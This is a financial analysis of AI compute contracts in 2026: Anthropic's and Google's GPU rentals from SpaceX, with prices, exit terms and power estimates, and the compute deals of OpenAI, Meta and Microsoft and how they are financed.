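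The early projects have run into problems that cloud customers don't have to deal with. The neocloud Fluidstack objected to some of Anthropic's designs because swings in power could cut off the supply and damage equipment. In upstate New York, TeraWulf had to compete for electricians with the builders of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium, so the companies asked the local union to help find travelling electricians, at extra cost. Anthropic has also lowered its minimum site size, first to 200 megawatts and then to 50. Small sites are quicker to find and suit serving models to users, but are less useful for large training runs.

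### Security of supply against unused capacity

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described future demand for compute in December 2025 as a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that mistakes are hard to avoid. Anthropic had just bought too little compute. Its coding tool, Claude Code, became so popular that the company had to limit free use and raise some prices.

Comparing the price of reserved compute with the price of buying it later shows how much idle capacity a company can afford. Reserving is cheaper if the company uses the chips for more than this share of the time:

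break-even use = reserved price ÷ later price

If Anthropic reserves chips at Nscale's rate of about $4.60 an hour and the later price is the $11.50 in Google's contract with SpaceX, it breaks even by using 40% of them. It could leave more than half idle and still do better than if it had waited. But if a glut pushed the later price down to $3, reserving would be worse than waiting even with every chip busy. The contracts are therefore mainly a bet that compute will stay scarce. That bet looks safe through 2027, but Anthropic's contract with Google runs to 2033 and its contract with Amazon to 2036.

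Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time, which would reduce the company's margins. Revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Compute costs rose faster, by 77% in the third quarter, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.72, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Part of the loss came from the high price of short-term compute, which is a reason to sign more long-term contracts.

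Anthropic looks able to cover the next year's payments. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, about twice what it owes over the following 12 months. Its November share offering then raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although existing shareholders were selling too. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised earlier.

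Payments then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is only $68 billion a year. After two more quarters of 47% growth, revenue would more than cover the payments. If revenue stopped growing now, however, Anthropic would use up its reserves well before 2030. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners expects the company to return to profit within a quarter or two and then lose money again.

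If demand fell short, Anthropic would probably give up the SpaceX capacity first. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, slightly more than the average monthly minimums for all three big clouds combined. But SpaceX can end the contract on the same notice, so Anthropic can't count on keeping those chips if the shortage gets worse.

The 20-year leases would be the hardest to escape. Anthropic can stop replacing the chips after five years, but it would still owe rent on the building. It might find another tenant while buildings and power connections are scarce. But a slump deep enough to empty Anthropic's data centres would probably hit other AI companies too, and they would be looking for tenants at the same time.

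## SpaceX's compute contracts with Google and Anthropic

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took in more money from AI in the third quarter of 2026 than from rockets or satellite internet. Most of the AI money came from renting accelerators to companies whose AI models compete with its own. Its contracts with Anthropic and Google run into 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

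### How a rocket company came to rent out GPUs

SpaceX acquired its data centres through a merger with xAI, an AI company, which took effect on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Elon Musk already controlled both companies. xAI had built the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres for its own model, Grok, and by early 2026 the two had about one gigawatt of capacity.

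Grok wasn't earning nearly enough to pay for them. In the first quarter of 2026 the AI business lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, and in March Musk said that Grok needed to be rebuilt, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* (2026). Musk also said that the company didn't need all the capacity it had built, according to askhoma's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* (2026), which is a copy of a press report. Anthropic's first contract, at $1.25 billion a month, would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times the AI business's total revenue in the first quarter.

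The chips SpaceX rents out may not all have been idle, although Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes the rentals as earning money from "dormant capacity". SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May, according to a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), and it can't train Grok on GPUs that Anthropic is renting. Musk wrote that month that SpaceX "might need it back" if compute became very scarce, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

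### The agreement of 5 June

SpaceX signed its agreement with Google a week before its shares were due to start trading, and disclosed the main terms the same day. Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) quotes them at length.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Hardware | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with ordinary processors, memory and other components |
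| Full fee | $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 |
| Build-up | A reduced fee, of unstated size, while capacity grows through September 2026 |
| Late delivery | If GPUs are missing on 30 September and still missing a month later, Google may leave, or keep what it has and pay proportionally less |
| Exit | After 31 December 2026, either company may end the agreement on 90 days' notice |
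| Ownership | Google keeps its content, AI models and data |

Press accounts disagree about when Google's payments start and how long they last. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) gives the start as October 2025, eight months before the companies signed. That is a misprint, since Bloomberg's own version of the story, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), gives October 2026. Techzine gives the length as 32 months, but October 2026 through June 2029 is 33 months. Thirty-three monthly payments of $920 million total $30.4 billion.

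### The price of a GPU-hour

Dividing the monthly fee by the number of chips gives the price per GPU:

$920 million ÷ 110,000 = $8,364 a month

An average month has 730 hours, so Google pays about $11.46 per GPU-hour. That price also covers the other hardware, the building and the electricity.

Anthropic's price in June was much lower, as it had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or $5.27 per GPU-hour. Google seems to pay more than twice as much per GPU-hour, but probably for different chips. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 GPUs and about 300 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. By the conversion used earlier, an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts and a Blackwell GPU 2.5, so most of Colossus 1's GPUs are probably from the H100's generation. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, so Google's chips must be somewhere else, most likely at Colossus 2, where newer chips are more common.

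The table adjusts for this by counting each Blackwell GPU as 2.5 H100s. It assumes that the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 are H100s and that all the others are Blackwells.

| | Anthropic, June terms | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| GPUs | 325,000 | 110,000 |
| Fee per GPU-hour | $5.27 | $11.46 |
| H100 equivalents | 482,500 | 275,000 |
| Fee per H100 equivalent, per hour | $3.55 | $4.58 |

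On these assumptions, Google pays about 30% more than Anthropic for the same computing speed. The rest of the difference could be due to rising rents when Google signed, or to how urgently it needed the capacity. But if Google's chips were H100s or H200s, it would be paying more than three times as much as Anthropic for the same speed.

At Google's price, SpaceX could recover its investment in about a year, not counting electricity, staff and interest. If each GPU costs $50,000 with its share of the servers and network, as assumed earlier, six months of rent pays for it. A building and power plant at $20 billion per gigawatt would add another $50,000 per GPU, or six more months. Most landlords would want a tenant to commit for much longer before they built, but few can charge this much.

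### Six firm payments out of 33

If Google can first give notice on 1 January 2027, the agreement could end as early as the beginning of April. Google would then have made six full monthly payments, from October to March, totalling $5.5 billion, or 18% of the $30.4 billion reported in most headlines. It would also have paid the reduced fee during the build-up.

The published wording lets either company end the agreement after 31 December on 90 days' notice, which could also mean that notice sent in early October takes effect in early January. On that reading, only three full payments, or $2.8 billion, were guaranteed.

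Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter that analyses company filings, also calculates $5.5 billion, but considers it a generous upper limit because the firm months fall in the build-up, when the fee is lower. That reasoning conflicts with the Google agreement, in which the build-up ends in September and the full fee starts in October. The $5.5 billion depends only on SpaceX having delivered the GPUs.

Since both companies can leave, the contract price isn't really guaranteed to last until 2029. If the market rent for the same chips fell to $8 an hour in 2027, Google could save about $280 million a month by renting elsewhere, so SpaceX would have to cut its price to keep Google as a customer. If the rent rose to $15 an hour, SpaceX could ask for about $280 million a month more, and Google would have 90 days to agree or find 110,000 GPUs elsewhere. Google is less exposed to a glut than it would be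 under a normal three-year contract, but it has given up much of its protection against a worsening shortage.

### How much power the chips need

SpaceX disclosed how many GPUs Google would get, but accounts of the filing don't mention the model, which affects how much power the GPUs need. The table uses the same overheads as before, with a PUE of 1.2 for an efficient site and 1.4 for a typical one.

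| Chip | Rated power | 110,000 chips, PUE 1.2 | 110,000 chips, PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 700 W | 161 MW | 188 MW |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 1,200 W | 276 MW | 322 MW |

Most published estimates fit the older chips. Bloomberg assumed H200s and estimated "well over 100 megawatts", while Cape Fear Advisors estimated about 200 megawatts. Blackwells are more likely, for the reason given above and because SpaceX has been renting GB300s, a later Blackwell model, to another customer. About 300 megawatts is therefore the better estimate. Excluding cooling, the chips and their servers would use roughly a quarter of Colossus 2's IT power.

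### Whether SpaceX delivered on time

Neither company has publicly confirmed that all 110,000 GPUs were running by 30 September. The grace period ended a month later, and nobody has reported that Google left or cut its order. In October, Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) listed Google among the customers that bring in revenue for SpaceX's AI business. So Google probably has most of its chips, though it could have accepted fewer than planned. If SpaceX had delivered 99,000 GPUs, for example, Google could have kept them and paid $828 million a month.

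SpaceX's accounts offer another rough check on whether it had delivered much computing capacity to Google by September. Its AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter. About $5.03 billion came from its largest customer, almost certainly Anthropic, and the start-up Reflection AI owed $450 million at $150 million a month. Everything other than compute rental had brought in about $960 million in the previous quarter. Subtracting these three amounts leaves about $1.1 billion. Some of that could be Google's reduced fee during the build-up, but some is probably revenue from Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in 2026. The accounts are therefore consistent with a large delivery to Google but don't prove one. The fourth-quarter results should be clearer, because Google's full fee would add $2.8 billion.

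### Why Google rents from a rival

Google designs its own accelerators and builds its own data centres. As of April, it planned to spend $180–190 billion on capital equipment in 2026. It nevertheless rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, which develops a competing model. A Google Cloud spokesperson called the deal "bridge capacity" to meet higher-than-expected demand for Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for business AI agents.

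Other evidence supports this explanation. The Straits Times reports that Google Cloud's backlog, the work customers have contracted for but Google hasn't yet counted as revenue, nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion. Google can't build a data centre within months, however much it spends, while SpaceX was offering chips, a building and power, all ready by the autumn. Google may have been short of any one of the three. The exit terms also suit a bridge, since Google can leave as soon as its own sites open. However, a contract to June 2029 fits oddly with Google's description of the deal as "short-term".

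Google has also promised many of its own chips to other customers. Its contract to supply Anthropic with TPUs until 2033 is worth an average of about $1.4 billion a month. Google could in principle have kept those TPUs for Gemini, but it would have lost years of revenue from Anthropic to cover a shortage that might last a few quarters. Paying SpaceX a high price for a short time may well be cheaper.

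Google doesn't have to run Gemini on the GPUs it rents. Many cloud customers have software written for Nvidia chips, and Google could move their workloads to SpaceX's data centres and use the freed capacity for Gemini Enterprise. Google hasn't described how it divides the work between SpaceX's data centres and its own.

A more cynical reading is that Google signed the contract to help SpaceX's stock market listing succeed, because it owns shares in the company. News Ghana's *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million* (2026) reports that Google invested in 2015, when SpaceX was worth $12 billion. By June 2026, Google probably owned about 5% of SpaceX, which was seeking a valuation of more than $1.75 trillion. For Google to recover $5.5 billion through its shares alone, the contract would have had to raise SpaceX's value by about $110 billion, or 6%. That is possible, but Google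 would have had to count on it. It seems more likely that Google needed the compute and welcomed the deal's effect on its shares.

Google could also earn enough from the compute to cover the rent. In Holbrook and colleagues' best case, a developer earns $100 billion a year from each gigawatt by selling access to its own model. At that rate, Google would earn about $28 billion a year from 276 megawatts. The rent is $11 billion a year, so Google would break even at 40% of the best case, ignoring its other costs.

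On 28 November Musk wrote on X that "Google has expressed interest in renting more compute from us", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Musk says Google wants to rent more computing power from SpaceX*. He gave no amount or date. Google and SpaceX didn't immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to Business Standard's *Google interested in renting more computing capacity from SpaceX*. The claim remains unconfirmed, and Musk benefits if customers seem to be competing for his chips. If Google does sign for more, it will have needed the "bridge" for longer than it expected in June.

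### Anthropic's agreement, from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month

Anthropic signed first, in early May, and has expanded its agreement several times since. The companies disclosed the terms in stages, so reports from different months give very different totals.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the terms | Monthly fee | Capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic's announcement | Not given | All of Colossus 1 | Not given |
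| 20 May | SpaceX's prospectus | $1.25 billion | Parts of Colossus 1 and 2 | Nearly $45 billion |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 GPUs | $44–46 billion |
| September | Anthropic's confidential draft, through Reuters | Not reported | Not reported | $84.5 billion |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion |

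Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) covers the May terms. Verdict (2026) reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, announced the expansion to Colossus 2. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) covers the changes from June to October.

Anthropic expects full delivery in December. Accounts of the October terms don't include the number of GPUs, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is for more chips and how much is due to a higher price. At Google's rate, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 221,000 more GPUs, which would need about 550 megawatts.

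Together with the earlier contracts, that brings the capacity SpaceX has rented out to roughly 1.4 gigawatts. Of the earlier contracts, Anthropic's first 325,000 GPUs would need about 560 megawatts, Google's 276 and Reflection AI's perhaps 45. SpaceX's entire compute capacity in the second quarter was also 1.4 gigawatts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It has certainly built more since then, but on these assumptions it has rented out far more than just the capacity Grok didn't need.

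The exit terms also changed. In June, either company could give 90 days' notice after three months, so the agreement could have ended by early November. Under the October terms, Anthropic has two agreements, and either company can give notice only after an agreement's initial period ends, in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. Cape Fear Advisors puts the earliest exits in early April and at the end of May, while Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) puts them in late April and late June. Both calculations are correct, but Anthropic's prospectus names only the months, and the first counts from the beginning of each month and the second from the end.

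Anthropic is probably committed to paying between $12 billion and $22 billion from December on. The amount is near the low end if nearly all the rent falls under the agreement that can end first, in early April, and near the high end if nearly all of it falls under the other agreement, which might run to the end of June. Anthropic has probably paid another $10–13 billion for May to November, so at least 70% of the $120.5 billion is optional.

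The end date may have moved as well. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the payments would reach $120.5 billion sometime between late July and early December 2029, but the June agreement was due to end in May 2029. The companies have either extended the term or set a ceiling above what they expect Anthropic to pay.

In November, a post on X claimed that Anthropic had told analysts at a meeting that the contract would end much sooner, by mid-2027. Neither company confirmed the claim, and Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

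Anthropic does have a reason to leave when it can, because short-term compute costs it more than capacity under long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the third-quarter loss to the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on such compute. Anthropic's own explanation, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), also includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the expensive compute reduced its profit but didn't cause the loss by itself.

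Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its own data centres open. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the SpaceX capacity could end before the replacements are ready, because SpaceX can give notice from January and some of the planned replacements still depend on suppliers finding money, sites or permits. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion by September 2027 under contracts that are still conditional or can be cancelled. Its firm contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft would help fill a gap if those companies deliver on schedule.

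### SpaceX's new main business

SpaceX's revenue rose 161% in the year to the third quarter, to $14.6 billion. Its largest business is AI, which it now calls Super Intelligence (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

| Business | Third-quarter revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $7.56 billion | 52% |
| Satellite internet and other connectivity | $5.25 billion | 36% |
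| Space | $1.77 billion | 12% |

The AI business lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter. In the third quarter, SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which $2.37 billion came from connectivity, leaving about $420 million for AI and rockets together. Renting out compute has therefore greatly improved the AI business's finances and may have made it profitable.

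Two customers supplied just over half of SpaceX's revenue, with "Customer B" accounting for 34.5% and "Customer A" for 16.6% (Business Today, 2026). SpaceX named neither, but Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. The amounts are consistent with this, since Customer B paid about $5.03 billion in the same quarter that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute. Customer A could be a government agency, since SpaceX has large contracts with the US Space Force.

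SpaceX is about to depend more on Anthropic. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be 49% of SpaceX's revenue if revenue from all other sources stayed at its third-quarter level.

The headline totals are a poor measure of how much future revenue is secure. The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Secures Multi-Year $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google* (2026) puts the Anthropic and Google contracts at more than $70 billion if both run to the end. SiliconANGLE reports that SpaceX counted only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, probably because customers can cancel most of the rest. Reflection AI's contract could bring in $6.3 billion by the end of 2029, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), which is less than Anthropic would pay in three months.

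SpaceX's capital spending in the third quarter was $19.6 billion, a third more than its revenue. Gerut reports that analysts expect capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and the company's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. In November SpaceX announced a further $74 billion for data centres at Starbase in southern Texas and in Cochise County, Arizona. At the roughly $40 billion per gigawatt assumed above, that would pay for a little under two gigawatts if it covers chips as well as buildings and power.

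Data centres of that size will last for decades, while SpaceX's main tenants, Anthropic and Google, can leave in 2027. SpaceX is betting that somebody will pay a good price for the capacity even if they do. If a glut lowered Google's rate from $11.46 to the $3 or so that a Blackwell earned in late 2025, the same 110,000 GPUs would bring in about $240 million a month instead of $920 million.

### Rivals that depend on each other

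In May the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it should publish its agreements with Anthropic in full. American companies have to publish contracts that their business substantially depends on. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX replied that it didn't depend on Anthropic, because either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". Musk had written a few days earlier that SpaceX, rather than Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

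That argument was reasonable in June and is weaker now. SpaceX could probably replace a customer that left because of a disagreement, since other companies are short of compute too. But a third of its revenue comes from Anthropic, and Anthropic is most likely to leave if demand for AI falls or cheaper compute becomes available. Other customers would then also be cutting back or asking for lower prices.

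Anthropic depends on SpaceX at least as heavily. If Customer B is Anthropic, SpaceX received about half of the $9.86 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. SpaceX provides a smaller share of Anthropic's capacity, because its compute costs more per unit. Losing that capacity within 90 days would still force Anthropic to limit its customers' use or take chips away from research.

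Musk's record gives Anthropic some reason to worry that he could end the contract suddenly. On 12 February he called the output of Anthropic's model Claude "misanthropic and evil", and less than three months later he was renting the company a data centre. A sudden end is less likely because SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year while it is borrowing to build, unless it had another tenant ready or a model of its own that could earn as much. SpaceX is more likely to demand higher rent, and the exit clause makes it easy to do so.

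Google is in a safer position because it has its own chips and data centres, and its rent to SpaceX is small compared with its capital spending. Its shares in SpaceX let it benefit if SpaceX does well but give it almost no control, because Musk was due to hold about 82% of the votes after the listing. Google also supplied computing and networking for SpaceX's Starlink satellites about five years ago, and a SpaceX rocket launched Google's prototype orbital computer in October.

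Google and SpaceX are also connected through Anthropic. Google owns shares in both Anthropic and SpaceX. It sells TPU capacity to Anthropic and rents GPUs from SpaceX, and SpaceX rents other GPUs to Anthropic. All three companies develop competing models. If Anthropic's revenue fell, Google could therefore lose a customer and both its investments could lose value, but the GPUs it rents from SpaceX could also become cheaper.

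Outsiders know little about what Google and Anthropic may do with the chips. Google keeps the rights to its models and data, which matters because a competitor runs the machines that store them. Accounts of the June filing mention no limits on what Google may train or run there. SpaceX has not published the Anthropic agreements themselves, so any conditions on how Anthropic uses the chips remain private.

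Both tenants also face a legal risk at Colossus 2, where part of the power comes from the gas turbines in Mississippi that the NAACP has asked a court to stop. If the court stopped them before SpaceX had replaced them, SpaceX would have to decide whether to cut capacity first for Anthropic, Google or Grok.

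## Compute deals of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and how they are financed

OpenAI has signed contracts for about $730 billion of compute, slightly more than Anthropic's $672 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). Both totals count contracts at their full value, including ceilings the customer may never reach. Microsoft comes next with $71 billion, then Meta with $65 billion. Both build much of their own capacity and rent to cover shortfalls.

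Anthropic had to describe its rights to cancel compute contracts in the filing for its share listing. OpenAI has published no such filing, so outsiders mostly don't know which of its contracts it could cancel.

### What OpenAI has signed, and what is running

*730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026) breaks OpenAI's total down by supplier. Its last column divides the most OpenAI could pay each supplier by that supplier's whole order backlog, which gives an upper limit on OpenAI's share of the backlog.

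| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Terms | Largest possible share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Up to 4.5 gigawatts, about five years from 2027 | 45% |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Services from its Azure cloud | 37% |
| Amazon | $138 billion | A $38 billion contract, later raised by $100 billion | 24% |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Three contracts | 17% |
| Cerebras | Over $20 billion | Through 2028 | Not calculated |

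Much less capacity is running. The clearest example of delivered capacity is Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, which had 824 megawatts of IT power in November, about a fifth of the 4.5 gigawatts. Oracle says the campus is nearly complete and that OpenAI trained its Astra model there, according to Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026). The next site, in Shackelford County, has its permits. In late November, Oracle expected servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips within weeks.

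OpenAI has also announced plans for particular chips. These plans overlap with the cloud contracts, because a cloud company often buys the chips that OpenAI uses. In October 2025 OpenAI announced six gigawatts of AMD GPUs and ten gigawatts of custom chips developed with Broadcom. In August 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts by 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. The three plans total 28 gigawatts.

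AMD's new Helios racks are already running work for OpenAI. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the neocloud TensorWave agreed in November to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years. That is equivalent to about 8% of the six gigawatts.

OpenAI's revenue is small compared with these promises. It ended November with $50 billion in annualised revenue, about 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. The Oracle contract alone would cost $60 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. OpenAI says its revenue from businesses doubled on an annualised basis in the third quarter and that its advertising is growing quickly. But total revenue growth has reportedly stalled since, and OpenAI is now trying to raise $20 billion from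 investors instead of $30 billion or more.

### What Meta and Microsoft rent and buy

In 2025 Meta agreed to rent computing from Google, reportedly for more than $10 billion over six years, and from CoreWeave for up to $14.2 billion through 2031. Microsoft signed with the neoclouds Nebius, for at least $17.4 billion, and IREN, for $9.7 billion. These four deals are well under half of the $136 billion that AIStockWire now counts for Meta and Microsoft.

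Some of Microsoft's rented capacity is late, and it has cut its planned 2026 capital spending from $175 billion to $170 billion as a result. One supplier, IREN, had aimed to reach more than $4 billion in annualised contract revenue by the end of 2026, but now expects to get there in January or February 2027. It says Microsoft asked for changes to the network design so that it could serve the newest frontier models (金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026)). If so, the delay was at least partly Microsoft's choice to wait for a better system.

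Meta spends much more on buying chips and building data centres than on renting. In February 2026 it agreed to buy about $50 billion of chips from Nvidia and about $60 billion from AMD, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta*. It also owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and pays the same share of their expected cost of $41 billion. The other owners put up most of the money, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana.

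### Four ways to divide the cost and the risk

Under its contract with OpenAI, Oracle pays for the data centres and chips before it can charge OpenAI for using them. Assuming five years at full capacity, the price is about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. That is less than the $16 billion Anthropic will pay Nscale, so Oracle could probably find other tenants at a higher price as long as compute stays scarce.

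Oracle said in November that it had raised all the money it needed. It sold $20 billion of shares earlier in its financial year, then sold another $10 billion of shares and borrowed $10 billion. The new debt costs 7% to 8.5% a year, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Oracle's plan also relies on customers paying in advance or supplying their own equipment, and on credit from its suppliers. The company already owes about $167 billion including leases, and its credit rating is one step above junk. It doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year, so a late payment from OpenAI would hurt its finances.

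SB Energy plans nine buildings with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity at a campus in Ohio. OpenAI will lease them for 20 years and fill them almost entirely with Nvidia hardware. Nvidia is guaranteeing the rent and may have to pay it if OpenAI stops. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) explains that each guarantee starts only when a building is ready for use, the first of them in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure then rises with each new building, to a maximum of $105 billion, and falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

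The guarantee is capped at about $25 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the usual cost of a building and its power plant, so it probably covers little of the cost of chips. The guarantee lets SB Energy borrow against Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's. Until a building is finished, SB Energy and its lenders carry the risk without Nvidia's help.

OpenAI helps finance one of its suppliers, Cerebras, a small company that designs its own AI chips. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion and holds warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is worth almost 40 times the supplier's 2025 revenue of $510 million. OpenAI gets another source of chips, and the warrants give it a share of the gain if its orders make Cerebras more valuable.

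IREN borrows to build the data centre and buy the GPUs for its contract with Microsoft. Lenders can rely on Microsoft's payments to repay the debt because Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating. A smaller AI company might have to pay up front to reassure them. IREN's chief executive said another customer is prepaying about 90% of the cost of the GPUs for its five-year contract (NewsBreak's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*).

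### How bitcoin miners became suppliers

Bitcoin miners compete to earn new coins by using specialised chips to solve a mathematical puzzle. They need large amounts of cheap electricity, so for years they signed power contracts and built substations, often in places where nobody else wanted to put a data centre. IREN, Core Scientific and TeraWulf started as Bitcoin miners.

Core Scientific now rents most of its capacity to CoreWeave. Its mining sheds weren't suitable for AI because they were built for machines that can run on fan cooling and switch off during a power shortage, so the company in effect kept the land and the power supply and replaced almost everything else. CoreWeave agreed to pay for 590 megawatts of this work. By November 2026 Core Scientific had built five campuses and was charging CoreWeave for 485 megawatts, according to NewsBreak's *Core Scientific Q3 2026 Earnings Call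 Transcript*.

The cost of replacing the power supply gives a rough idea of what it was worth. An off-grid gas plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so one for 590 megawatts would cost about $3 billion, excluding any losses from the long wait for it.

Core Scientific's adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation rose from $41 million to more than $130 million in a single quarter. That is roughly $1 million a year for each megawatt it was charging for. IREN's new five-year contract brings in $22 million a year per megawatt, but IREN also has to buy the GPUs, which cost roughly $20 million per megawatt. Core Scientific takes a smaller, safer share, and CoreWeave bears the risk that the chips lose value.

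The main danger for a landlord is a tenant that can't pay. Core Scientific reduced that risk by having CoreWeave pay for construction. TeraWulf reduced it with a guarantee from Google, which agreed in 2025 to cover up to about $3.2 billion of the obligations of TeraWulf's tenant, the neocloud Fluidstack, in return for warrants for TeraWulf shares. Core Scientific's next tenant is AMD, which has contracted for 530 megawatts, presumably so that its customers have somewhere to run its chips. Core Scientific is considering issuing bonds to pay for that project. It plans to stop mining by 2027 and only lease out capacity.

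SB Energy, the landlord in Ohio, is part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and is known for building solar farms and batteries. Like the miners, it knows how to find land and get a grid connection. It is less proven as a landlord than Core Scientific, because OpenAI won't use the first Ohio building until 2028 at the earliest.

### From Nvidia to Meta and back

In early November Meta said it would sell $97.5 billion of shares, $60 billion of them gradually. Nvidia promised to buy $3 billion of the shares, or 4.8 million at the offer price of $625. Meta will spend much of the money on data centres and chips, including chips it had already agreed to buy from Nvidia.

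Suppose Meta spends all of Nvidia's $3 billion investment on Nvidia chips. Nvidia gets its cash back and reports $3 billion of revenue. It keeps about 75% of its revenue after the direct cost of making its products, so it ends up with $3 billion of Meta shares for chips that cost it roughly $750 million to make. A chipmaker with such high margins can therefore gain a lot by funding a customer that couldn't otherwise afford its chips.

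Meta didn't need Nvidia's money to buy the chips. It had $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and Nvidia's $3 billion investment is only 6% of the $50 billion order. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could also have sold $3 billion worth of them to another buyer, so its investment hasn't created any extra sales.

AMD is investing $1 billion in Meta and has given it warrants for about 10% of AMD's shares. If Meta uses them, AMD's other shareholders will in effect have given Meta a discount on its chips. AMD has also said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, whose contract with AMD is probably worth more than $20 billion. AMD's investment could cover up to a quarter of what Anthropic pays it, so the Anthropic deal is a better example of a circular deal than the Meta one.

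### Whether supplier financing inflates demand

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. James Kisner of Water Tower Research says a cynic could accuse Nvidia of "generating" its own demand (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). Fakti.bg reports that companies Nvidia backs could provide about a quarter of its revenue next year. If these companies are buying chips with money from Nvidia, its sales overstate how much others are willing to pay for AI.

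Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that several chipmakers are planning production on the assumption that the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, will buy from all of them. For example, OpenAI has plans for 28 gigawatts of chips, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could each expand production to supply their part, while OpenAI ends up needing less than the total.

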